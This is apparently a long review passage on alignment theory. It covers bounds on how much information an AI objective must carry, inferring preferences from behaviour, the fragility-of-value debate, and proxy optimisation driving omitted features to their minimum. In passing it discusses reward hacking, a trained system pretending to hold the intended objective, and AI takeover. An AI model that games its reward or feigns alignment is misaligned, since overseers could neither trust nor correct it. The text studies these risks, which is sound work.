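Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger figure for their coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. At the top of that range, attainability is one in a billion, as in the worked example, so the whole difference comes from each outcome taking terabytes to specify instead of 9 bits. For *D* to equal one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

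Writing out one course of events in full might take a terabyte, but finding a safe one should take less, because many details make no difference to safety. If 99% of the terabyte recorded details nobody cared about, such as the exact millisecond of each request, 10 gigabytes per outcome would be enough. A billion such outcomes would still require ten million terabytes. The total falls to a gigabyte only if safe outcomes are about as common as in the worked example.

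How common safe outcomes are depends partly on what counts as a possible outcome. Nearly all terabyte-long strings of data are noise that no power grid would ever produce, so safe outcomes are extremely rare among them, but they could be fairly common among the futures that a real grid might have. Nobody has measured either factor, and the figures are only an illustration.

### Does each outcome need its own judgement?

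If rewards are independent across outcomes, learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. If an agent learned that a citywide blackout on Monday would be terrible, it could infer nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Human values would then have no pattern, which is a much stronger claim than that they are complex. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2.

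Theorem 2 sorts outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The agent knows which outcomes share a cell, so one judgement about a blackout could cover every similar blackout. The bound has the same form as before, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the probability that the agent can produce at least one outcome in it.

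The paper argues that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to help much. It considers an environment without chance events and assumes that similar outcomes are equally attainable, so that in any given environment the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound does not change.

The opposite assumption gives a much lower bound. Suppose a cell contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The agent then has about a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one. The number of fallbacks drops from a billion to about 1.6, and the bound in the worked example drops from 9 billion bits to about 14.

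Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Every future in which a certain compound cures a disease requires that the compound works, so those futures are attainable together or not at all. But if the goal is for a power grid to run normally through June, the agent could almost never bring about one exact sequence of meter readings and customer calls, yet it could nearly always bring about some sequence in which the grid runs normally. For ordinary goals like this one, the independent case seems closer to the truth, and the bound is much weaker. A defender could reply that someone first has to tell the agent which differences between outcomes matter to people. Theorem 2 does not count that information, although it may be a large part of what people would need to convey.

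The condition that values are independent of what is attainable is also doubtful, because people build farms, hospitals and power grids to make good outcomes easier to reach.

A designer could also supply much less information by leaving some of the objective to be settled later. In the case with a billion groups, a designer who waited until the agent had found the attainable group would need about 9 bits instead of 9 billion. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning what people want as they act. An agent that asks questions is safe only if it asks before doing anything irreversible and the designer can tell whether an unfamiliar outcome is good. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a poor proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

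### Preferences that behaviour does not reveal

An AI may not be able to gather all these bits just by watching what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer who does not know how rational a person is cannot work out what that person wants from behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a woman who loses every game of chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play superbly. Even an AI that could predict her every move would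 not know which. Whatever the AI does on her behalf, it falls short under some reward function that fits her behaviour, by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and merely acts out a fixed routine. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of the sensible explanation gives another of similar complexity, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want.

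The argument depends on the sensible explanation being clearly more complex than these rivals, which is a conjecture. The paper supports it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a person's behaviour is itself very complex, and the shortest way to generate it might include a description of what the person really wants. The argument may also apply too widely. The whole history of the universe fits a "law" that simply lists every event, yet a preference for simplicity still seems to help physicists find better laws. This reply is weaker against the reversed explanation, because two extra minus signs add very little complexity.

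Deciding between a reward function and its opposite takes only one bit, but no amount of passive observation is guaranteed to supply it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a simple proof that if two situations would leave identical records but call for different actions, a method that relies only on the records must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many records it has. Reliable statements of what a person prefers, or experiments that change the person's circumstances, can distinguish the two situations.

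Researchers who infer preferences therefore add assumptions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour alone does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once, so economists and computer scientists add assumptions, though different ones. For instance, if researchers assume that a serving player wants to win the game, they can infer more about what the player believes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's mistakes become negligible on average, the behaviour reveals the best action in each situation but nothing general about how the other actions compare. The observer can infer more by assuming that the learner makes worse mistakes less often, according to a particular formula.

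Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) derives another set of minimum requirements by modeling alignment as a conversation about *M* objectives. The *N* participants, some human and some AI, begin with different beliefs. They exchange messages until, with high probability, every pair's estimates of how well each objective is satisfied differ by at most a tolerance *ε*. The model assumes that participants reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

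Even so, in the worst case they must exchange at least a constant multiple of *M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*) bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. In conversations where each message changes beliefs only gradually, the minimum also grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. Fifty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish about 10¹⁵ states.

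Participants with limited computing power have to learn by sampling, and rare dangers take especially many samples to find. Nayebi constructs a case in which a rare "needle in a haystack" makes two participants' beliefs differ only slightly, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of states. He concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and few samples. He recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

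These worst-case results prove that some objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, but they don't show that human values are among them. In the model, all participants share the same scoring function for each objective but can disagree about the state of the world, so it covers disagreement about values only if the state includes facts about what is valuable. Nayebi also proves that participants with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement after a number of messages that grows polynomially with the numbers of objectives, participants and states. The amount of communication could therefore be manageable when all three are small.

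### Does pretraining supply the missing bits?

If a language model learns nearly everything about human values in pretraining, its initial training on human writing, developers may need to add only a short pointer to that knowledge.

A short pointer works only because earlier training has already narrowed down the possibilities. A defender of the lower bounds can correctly reply that a bound on the total information applies regardless of when the system receives it, but this doesn't show that the total is too much to supply. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the training text would be part of the designer's message, and text is much cheaper to obtain than new human feedback. Thirty trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) contain very roughly 10¹⁵ bits, about 100,000 times the 9 billion bits in the worked example. But a million terabytes, near the low end of the estimate for the coding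 agent, is about 8,000 times more than the text contains. Only a fraction of the text is about what people value, so the useful amount is even smaller.

Human writing may also help an AI infer preferences from behaviour, because people write down what they want and describe some of their own choices as mistakes. An AI that trusts these statements makes a normative assumption, but one that most people would accept in ordinary cases. The statements are not perfectly reliable, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

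A system can have information about what people value without optimising for it, so that information counts towards the bound only if it shapes the proxy that the system optimises. If a power company took a model trained on everything written about blackouts and rewarded it only for a low outage count, the resulting objective would contain almost none of that information.

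## Does a small error in an objective lose most of what people value?

An AI system could have an objective that captures most of what people care about but gets one thing wrong. If human values are complex, such near misses greatly outnumber exact matches. According to the *fragility of value* thesis, strongly optimising for a near miss would lose most of what people care about. A wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend.

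A small error often matters less than it does in a phone number. A soup missing one of its ten ingredients may taste almost the same, although a cake without flour will not. So anyone defending the thesis needs a reason to think human values are more like the phone number or the cake than the soup.

### Yudkowsky's three minds

The thesis comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morals and metamorals. Metamorals, his term, are roughly the standards people use to criticise and improve their morals. He illustrates the claim with imaginary minds that have almost all human values but lack one.

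One of these minds lacks boredom. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. A third mind values everything people value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody experiences the enjoyment of them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

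He claims that leaving out any one of several values would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and suggests that losing any one would lose most of the future's expected value. But he adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that happened to evolve just these few qualities. This implies that a mind could lack many other human values without making the future worthless.

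Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. A mind that never tries anything new will miss opportunities, but it can explore efficiently without valuing novelty. Suppose it has a million hours to fill and a thousand possible experiences, each an hour long. It can try all of them in the first thousand hours and repeat the best one for the remaining 999,000. In his view, humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful strategy, exploring, into a desire that persists when exploring is no longer useful.

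Yudkowsky also answers people who think it narrow-minded to insist on human values. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings pursuing pleasures he could never understand, and says this is what the future looks like if things go *right*. But wanting a varied and surprising galaxy is itself a human value, and a system whose only objective was making paperclips would do nothing to bring one about. He suspects that people who say they would accept any alien values are picturing a lively civilisation rather than a universe of paperclips with nobody in it.

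Each of the three examples combines two claims. The first, that the mind would drive the missing value to zero, depends on how optimisers treat things their objectives leave out. The second, that losing this one value would spoil the rest, depends on how values combine. If a future's worth were the sum of its pleasure, knowledge, novelty and so on, an endlessly repeated experience would score nothing for novelty but could still score very highly for pleasure. It would be worthless only if the other values didn't count without novelty. Many people do judge such a future worthless, but some would regard an eternity of bliss as a very good outcome.

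### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, restates the thesis so that it doesn't depend on particular missing values. *Value fragility* is the claim that, for any two value systems that differ at least slightly, a future optimised intensely for one will by default be worth little according to the other. Neither system has to be human, so an AI might value a human-run future as little as humans would value one run by the AI.

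The general claim has clear exceptions. A universe full of paperclips would completely satisfy someone whose only wish was for at least one paperclip to exist, though a paperclip maximiser would be very dissatisfied with a universe that contained only one. People who mainly want to prevent suffering could accept a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock. The claim can also fail if one agent is "nice", meaning that it cares somewhat about how things go by the other's standards. But this works only if the nice agent understands what the other wants and cares enough to act on it, and the other can be satisfied without a large share of the universe.

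Carlsmith thinks that constant talk of paperclips makes the fragility of value look more plausible than it should, because wanting paperclips is a large departure from human values. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd concept of each. It is far less clear whether such a system would do something terrible, or how much power it would need before its behaviour differed greatly from what people intended.

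Carlsmith also separates fragility from a claim about *reflection*, the process of thinking one's values through until they are consistent and one endorses them. Two sisters who disagree about how much animals matter might come to agree after long enough reflection, or they might still differ. He calls the view that reflection leads even slightly different minds to different values *extremely non-convergent reflection*.

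The claim that different minds would settle on different values is independent of fragility, the claim that small differences in values are disastrous. A wide range of minds might settle on the same values, even if any remaining difference would be disastrous. Or every mind might settle on slightly different values, yet find the futures the others chose fine. If both claims are true, almost anyone's ideal future would be nearly worthless to almost everyone else. Carlsmith's best guess is that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values. He also says it wouldn't surprise him if futures built on various other people's values were pretty great.

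Reflection would help correct an AI's errors only if the AI started close enough to our values to reach the same conclusions we would, and then acted on them. Convergence among humans doesn't show that an AI would do either.

### Would many competing AIs soften the effect?

The future might contain many powerful AI systems with different objectives, none of which exactly matches yours. Carlsmith asks whether this would be any better for you than a future run by one of them. A pessimist can imagine the systems dividing up the universe and filling one share with paperclips, another with staples and another with drawing pins. You would probably value this mixture no more than paperclips alone. The systems might also gain so much from trading with one another that they end up acting like a single agent with a combined utility function that still isn't yours.

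Carlsmith reports that many people nevertheless expect competition to help, and he looks for a good reason to think so. Having more agents makes it more likely that one of them shares your values, but the chance remains small if the match must be exact. Rivals might also stop each agent from pushing its objective to an extreme, but he struggles to find a compelling example in which this would make the outcome better for a bystander.

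A commenter on the essay gave the example of a completely selfish person. His goals are very different from those of the other eight billion people on Earth, who could easily take everything he owns. Laws, moral norms and respect for other people usually stop them, so he can live quite well by his own standards. This is good evidence that a society can protect values that most of its members don't share. But the selfish person has property, legal rights and neighbours who disapprove of robbing him, while Carlsmith's question is about someone whose values have no power behind them. And AI systems might not have norms that protect humans.

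### Learned values and learned faces

Grace doubts that Yudkowsky's examples show much about small errors. Each example removes a whole value, so she thinks they show only that losing one part of human values entirely can ruin a future. She finds "fragile" an odd word for this. By the same reasoning, one could call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face.

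Systems that learn to draw faces from photographs do not leave out the nose. Grace looked at a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist and found that almost none of the faces had obvious errors, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as an adult listing human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace guesses that in 2009, writing values down by hand seemed closer to the actual plan, and that people kept believing a small error would lose most of what they value even after machine learning had changed which errors were likely.

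Grace also asks for an example of an objective close enough to a human's that a system could end up with it after a lot of training, but that would still be an absolute disaster. She wonders whether the AI would have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. She doesn't know how to describe such a case.

A simple calculation supports her distinction between small errors and deletions. Suppose a future's value is √(pleasure × novelty), and an AI has one unit of resources to divide between the two. If either is missing, the future is worthless, as in Yudkowsky's example. The best division is half each, which gives a value of 0.5. Now suppose the AI's objective has the same form but gives pleasure a weight of 60% and novelty 40%. The AI divides the resources in those proportions, and the value is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, which is 98%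 of the best possible. Even weights of 90% and 10% preserve 60% of the best possible value. The value falls to zero only if the AI gives pleasure or novelty no weight. But if the AI's objective treated the two as interchangeable, it would spend everything on whichever one it weighted more, and the future would be worthless.

Yudkowsky has sometimes gone beyond claims about deletions. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI produced would fall rapidly. That may well be true of random changes to bytes, but a change that is small in bytes can be large in meaning, as when someone deletes the word "not" from a contract. The errors of a system that learns from examples are usually small in a different sense, in that its judgements are close to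 people's in cases like the ones it has seen. Whether value is fragile therefore depends partly on how one measures the size of an error.

In online discussions of Grace's essay, critics objected that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an AI pursuing an objective looks for whichever outcome scores highest. If you search for the image that a face-recognition network rates as most facelike, you may well get something that doesn't look human. Others answered that nobody generates faces that way, and that people don't look for friends by seeking out whatever would most strongly activate their sense of friendliness. Both sides can agree that the network has learned faces well, but they disagree about whether a powerful AI would search for extremes.

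Grace herself mentions a way training could produce very large errors. A system might understand its situation and pretend to have the intended objective when its real objective could be almost anything. The error would then be large, so the danger wouldn't depend on whether small errors lose most of what people value.

### Value as a product of factors

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that even a rich, peaceful and free society could easily miss most of the value it could have achieved. This kind of fragility doesn't require an AI to go wrong.

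The essay uses a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the *best feasible future*, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. A *mostly-great future* is worth more than 0.5, and a *eutopia*, or near-best future, is worth more than 0.9. These numbers represent preferences between gambles, so if a future is worth 0.4, a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction is better than getting that future for certain.

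Moorhouse and MacAskill give many examples of single flaws that could make a society lose most of its potential. People might own digital minds as property even though those minds matter morally. Or they might give digital minds the vote, and a fast-growing digital population might soon control everything, which would be a great loss if human values are distinctively important. They might fill the world with blissful machines that have no friendships or knowledge. But if only conscious experience matters, the mistake would be to use resources for friendship and knowledge instead of more bliss. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. The flaws might also be hard to notice, just as the wrongness of slavery or the subjugation of women was not obvious even to the victims in many past societies.

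Forethought models the value of the future as a product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to show how one flaw could do so much damage. Each factor's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With one factor, half of all futures reach at least half of the maximum value. With two, the product must exceed ½, so if one factor scores 0.8, the other must score above 0.625. Averaging over all scores for the first factor gives a probability of ½ − ½ ln 2, or about 15%. The probability falls to about 3.3% with three factors and about 0.08% with five. The average score on each factor is still 0.5, but the average value of the future falls from 0.25 with two factors to about 0.03 with five.

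These figures compare each future with a perfect score on every factor, a harder test than comparing it with the best feasible future. If we take a future at the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible one, it is worth about 0.64 on the original scale in the five-factor model. Roughly 0.6% of futures reach half of that, so mostly-great futures would still be rare.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If every factor fell between 0.8 and 1, as it might for a system that had learned human values well, the average future would have 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the maximum value. If the five factors always had equal scores, perhaps because a wise society handles every issue well, about 13% of futures would reach half the maximum, compared with 0.08% when the factors are independent. If the value of a future were the average of its factors rather than their product, half of all futures would reach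 half the maximum.

The model shows how value could be fragile, but it is not evidence that value works this way. For evidence, Moorhouse and MacAskill appeal partly to individual lives. Someone with good relationships, plenty of money and physical health may suffer from severe depression, and their wellbeing might be closer to a typical person's than to that of the people with the best lives. The example suggests that one serious problem can cancel many advantages. However, a typical life is still worth something, whereas Yudkowsky's examples are supposed to leave almost nothing of value.

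### Easygoing and fussy moral views

How hard it is to reach a mostly-great future depends on the moral view used to judge it. Forethought calls a view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures are close to the best by its standards, and *fussy* if only a narrow range are. Forethought considers the futures that could follow if humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. A view is fussy if fewer than about 1% of these futures would be mostly great by its standards.

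Some views are fussy because of how they value scale. On a *linear* view, twice as many resources used equally well produce twice as much value. Humanity's descendants could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, if the best uses are many times better than ordinary ones.

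Other views put a ceiling on value, so that additional happy lives eventually add very little. Whether these views are more easygoing depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth value curve is almost a straight line, so in practice the view behaves like a linear one.

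The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. In that case, on a view that adds up good and bad things separately, even a tiny proportion of bad things can lose much of the possible value. Suppose that one star system full of flourishing people gets halfway to the ceiling on goodness, and that the same amount of misery gets halfway to an equally large limit on badness. Now imagine a civilisation that has spread to all 10²² reachable stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, to misery. Even if the civilisation is almost at the ceiling for goodness, subtracting the misery leaves it with no more than half of the possible value.

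A view can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such a view is probably easygoing, but they find its consequences odd. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by good elsewhere, would count as no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it mostly great. They conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy.

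Their conclusion also oddly implies, as they acknowledge, that people should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone confident that the guarantee is better could reasonably take this as evidence against fussy views. The argument also covers only moral views that can rank every uncertain prospect consistently, and some views cannot.

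A person who is unsure which view is right may not end up with a fussy one. In Forethought's example, someone splits their confidence equally among three views, a linear one that values a particular pleasant future at 0.0001 and two bounded ones that value it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this calculation assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that more plausible ways of comparing the views would give the linear one more influence.

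### Missing the best future is not the same as harming humans

Forethought calls the pleasant future in that example *common-sense utopia*. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or elsewhere and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature is thriving and animals suffer very little.

On the linear view, this future is worth 0.0001 or less, which puts it much closer to extinction than to the best feasible future. An AI objective that led to it would lose nearly all the value the future could have had. Yet this future would also be better for humans than anything that has happened so far. People would keep their lives and freedom, and most might never notice that anything was missing.

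*No Easy Eutopia* therefore gives little support to the claim that most AI objectives would kill people or take away their control. It does support the claim that an objective could easily lead to a future far short of the best possible one. That shortfall matters a great deal to someone with a fussy moral view, but much less to someone mainly concerned with human survival. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the future would be dull and pointless even in absolute terms, and showing that it would fall far short of the best possible one is not enough to establish that.

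A narrow target is also not always hard to hit. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to a small island, which a ship with good navigation can reach. Their essay is part of MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), which leaves whether people would aim at the right target to a separate essay. Whether an AI system would aim at the right target would depend on how well developers could choose and correct its objective.

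### Would other people's values be just as dangerous?

If small differences in values are enough to ruin a strongly optimised future, then optimising for another person's values might ruin it too. Carlsmith develops this objection in *An even deeper atheism*. The main theoretical argument for fragility is that two objectives can agree in familiar cases but diverge under extreme optimisation. That argument also applies to differences between humans.

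Real people would choose some of the futures that Yudkowsky gives as examples of ruin. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience forever, or with living in a machine that simulates a good life. If they still thought so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards a future shaped by their values would lose almost everything worthwhile. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each fill the universe with something the other considered worthless. Even people who agree about philosophy can come into conflict if they are selfish, because each wants what is best for themselves.

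Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that people can trust nobody but themselves with the future. They may not even be able to trust their future selves, since reading a book or falling in love could change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and presents it as a reason to re-examine the assumptions behind it. He thinks that a great many people, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than one full of paperclips.

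One could avoid the conclusion by arguing that humans would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough. People share their genes, the basic structure of their brains and much of their upbringing, but Carlsmith calls widespread convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Some apparent disagreements might disappear with better information, but it is hard to see why reflection would make Bob and Sally want the same person to prosper.

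People who care about one another may not need to share values, since someone can want her neighbours to get what they want without liking the same things. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagined a world where everyone wants tasty food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. Everyone there could still agree to build an AI that feeds everybody. The AI's objective has to include each person's values, but those values don't have to control it.

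Carlsmith suggests that the problem may be concentrated power. Humans have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly because laws, rival institutions and other checks stop any one person from controlling everything. Any agent, human or AI, would be frightening if it had complete control of the future and optimised it as hard as possible. This is why people can reasonably trust their neighbours with a vote but not with that much power. The argument is not very reassuring about AI, because powerful systems might upset the existing balance. Carlsmith adds that a balance among agents who care nothing for human welfare would not be enough, since agents with good values need at least enough power to protect those values.

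Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay applied the argument to population growth. If adding powerful agents with different values always made a person worse off, each of us should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of eight billion, since each person would have a larger share of the power, but few people believe this. The commenter thought that adding many human-level AIs might not make people worse off either, but allowed that it could end very badly if the AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. The comparison is also limited because an ordinary new person has no prospect of taking over the whole future.

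Grace uses differences between people to work out how accurate an AI's values need to be. She argues that human values are a region rather than a single point, because people would probably still differ after reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell inside this region, the future it produced would be no worse for you, on average, than one chosen by other humans. If you expect to be happy with most people's ideal futures, value can survive errors at least as large as the differences between people. If you expect to find those futures nearly worthless, value is very fragile, but an AI inside the region is no more dangerous than a human with the same power.

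This comparison works only for errors that resemble human disagreements. People who argue about justice or the right balance between pleasure and achievement are nearly all conscious, capable of sympathy and liable to get bored. An AI could agree with some of them about justice and still lack one of those qualities, and we can learn little about how bad that would be from the differences between people.

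## What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

Each of Yudkowsky's imaginary minds lacks one human value and creates a future without whatever that value concerns. But a mind that didn't care about novelty might leave some novelty in the world, because it would have no reason to remove it. The examples work only if removing what an objective leaves out helps achieve that objective.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, observed that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, a self-driving car whose only objective was to arrive as soon as possible would drive as fast as the engine and the bends allowed, giving up any amount of fuel or passenger comfort to save a tenth of a second. Not every omitted variable would go to an extreme. The objective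 also leaves out the volume of the radio, but changing it would not help the car arrive sooner.

Russell compares such systems to King Midas and the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

### A model with a limited budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned Russell's observation into a formal argument. Its model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers called *features*. True value rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. But every feature uses up part of a shared budget, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Each feature also has a lower bound.

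A person gives an AI a proxy that depends on only some of the features and rises with each of them. The remaining features are called *unmentioned*. The AI changes the world gradually, and the only assumptions about how it does this are that it stays within the budget and eventually reaches the highest possible proxy score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

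For example, suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a true value of 18. As the system raises the proxy score, it might pass through a state where all four equal 5 and true value is 20, the most the budget allows. But the proxy score can still rise if diversity and well-being fall, so the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at zero, and a true value of about 14.1.

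Every unmentioned feature ends at its minimum, for the following reason.

1. Suppose the AI has reached the highest possible proxy score while some unmentioned feature is still above its lower bound.
2. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged and frees some of the budget.
3. The AI can spend what it has freed on a feature the proxy includes, which raises the score.
4. So the score was not the highest possible after all.

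An AI has a reason to reduce diversity if preserving it takes up something the AI could use for its objective, even if the AI has nothing against diversity itself. This seems much like the competition for scarce resources in the resource-competition argument, so it is unclear whether the two arguments are separate.

Minimising a feature is not always disastrous. In the recommendation example, losing two of the four features entirely leaves true value about 29% below its maximum, because the features' contributions are added together. If they were multiplied instead, true value would be zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that the final state may be no worse than the alternatives, so they need a further condition to show that optimising the proxy does harm.

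### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is that, for any level of true value, the set of states that are within the budget and at least that good must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction, so someone who kept changing the world in one direction would eventually either run out of budget or fall below that level.

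When spending on advertising revenue has diminishing returns, each extra unit of budget adds less true value than the one before. Cutting other features to increase revenue may then be worthwhile at first, but it eventually does more harm than good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under compactness, optimising any incomplete proxy can make true value arbitrarily low, provided that the lower bound of some unmentioned feature is low enough. For example, among the feasible states with a true value of at least −1,000, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the AI could lower the unmentioned feature a little more and use the freed resources to raise its score. The highest proxy scores must therefore belong to states worth less than −1,000. The same reasoning works for any other level, whichever features the designer chose and however the AI searches.

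In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) gives an example where compactness fails and an omission does no harm. Two features, *x* and *y*, can add up to at most 5. True value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Giving up one unit of *x* always allows one more unit of *y*, which raises true value by 1, so an AI that ignored *x* would act exactly as one with the correct objective would.

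### Why compactness is both too weak and too strong

Neth argues that compactness does not correctly identify the cases where optimising a proxy does harm. His main example has two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), neither of which can fall below zero. True value is *x* + *y*, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the last. The best state within the budget has about 3.32 of each feature, for a true value of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone.

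The world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, and uses 16 of the 20 units of budget. The AI can spend the remaining 4 units on happiness without reducing beauty. After that, it has to give up some beauty for every further gain in happiness.

| Beauty (*y*) | Most happiness affordable (*x*) | True value (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

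As the AI trades beauty for happiness, true value rises from 6 to 6.58 and then falls to 4.25. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but the AI still does it because its objective leaves out beauty.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the AI ends in the same place but slightly improves the world, raising its true value from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds both in this case and in the one where optimisation does harm, which is why Neth considers the condition too weak. The theorem shows only that things would go badly if the lower bounds were low enough. If beauty could fall to −10, for example, the AI would reach a happiness of 4.32 and a true value of −5.68.

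Many of the things people care about have a natural minimum, such as zero trees in a forest, but reaching that minimum can still be a disaster. The minimum number of living people is also zero, and an AI that reduced the population to zero would have killed everyone.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any value function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose no state can be worth less than −10. Then the set of feasible states worth at least −10 includes every feasible state. Because the condition ignores the features' lower bounds, this set extends downwards without limit and is not compact. Neth shows that this restriction has nothing to do with whether proxies fail. He passes *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve, so that true value always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, but the states keep their old ranking, and an AI that starts at (3, 3) still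 makes the world worse. He adds that value functions without limits cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that account for the lower bounds. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. An AI that fully optimises the proxy minimises all the omitted features, so under this condition it can't reach the best outcome.

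Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum of money. The proxy is like a deal among only some of them, and it would be surprising if the best deal for the whole group gave nothing to the people left out of the first deal. But Minimal Balance does not imply that the AI makes things worse than they were. In the happiness and beauty example, the condition holds even when the AI starts at (2, 2) and improves the world.

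*Actual Balance* holds if, before the AI acts, some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Fully optimising the proxy then makes the world worse than it was. The condition holds at (3, 3), where the current state is worth 6 and no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where the current state is worth only 4.

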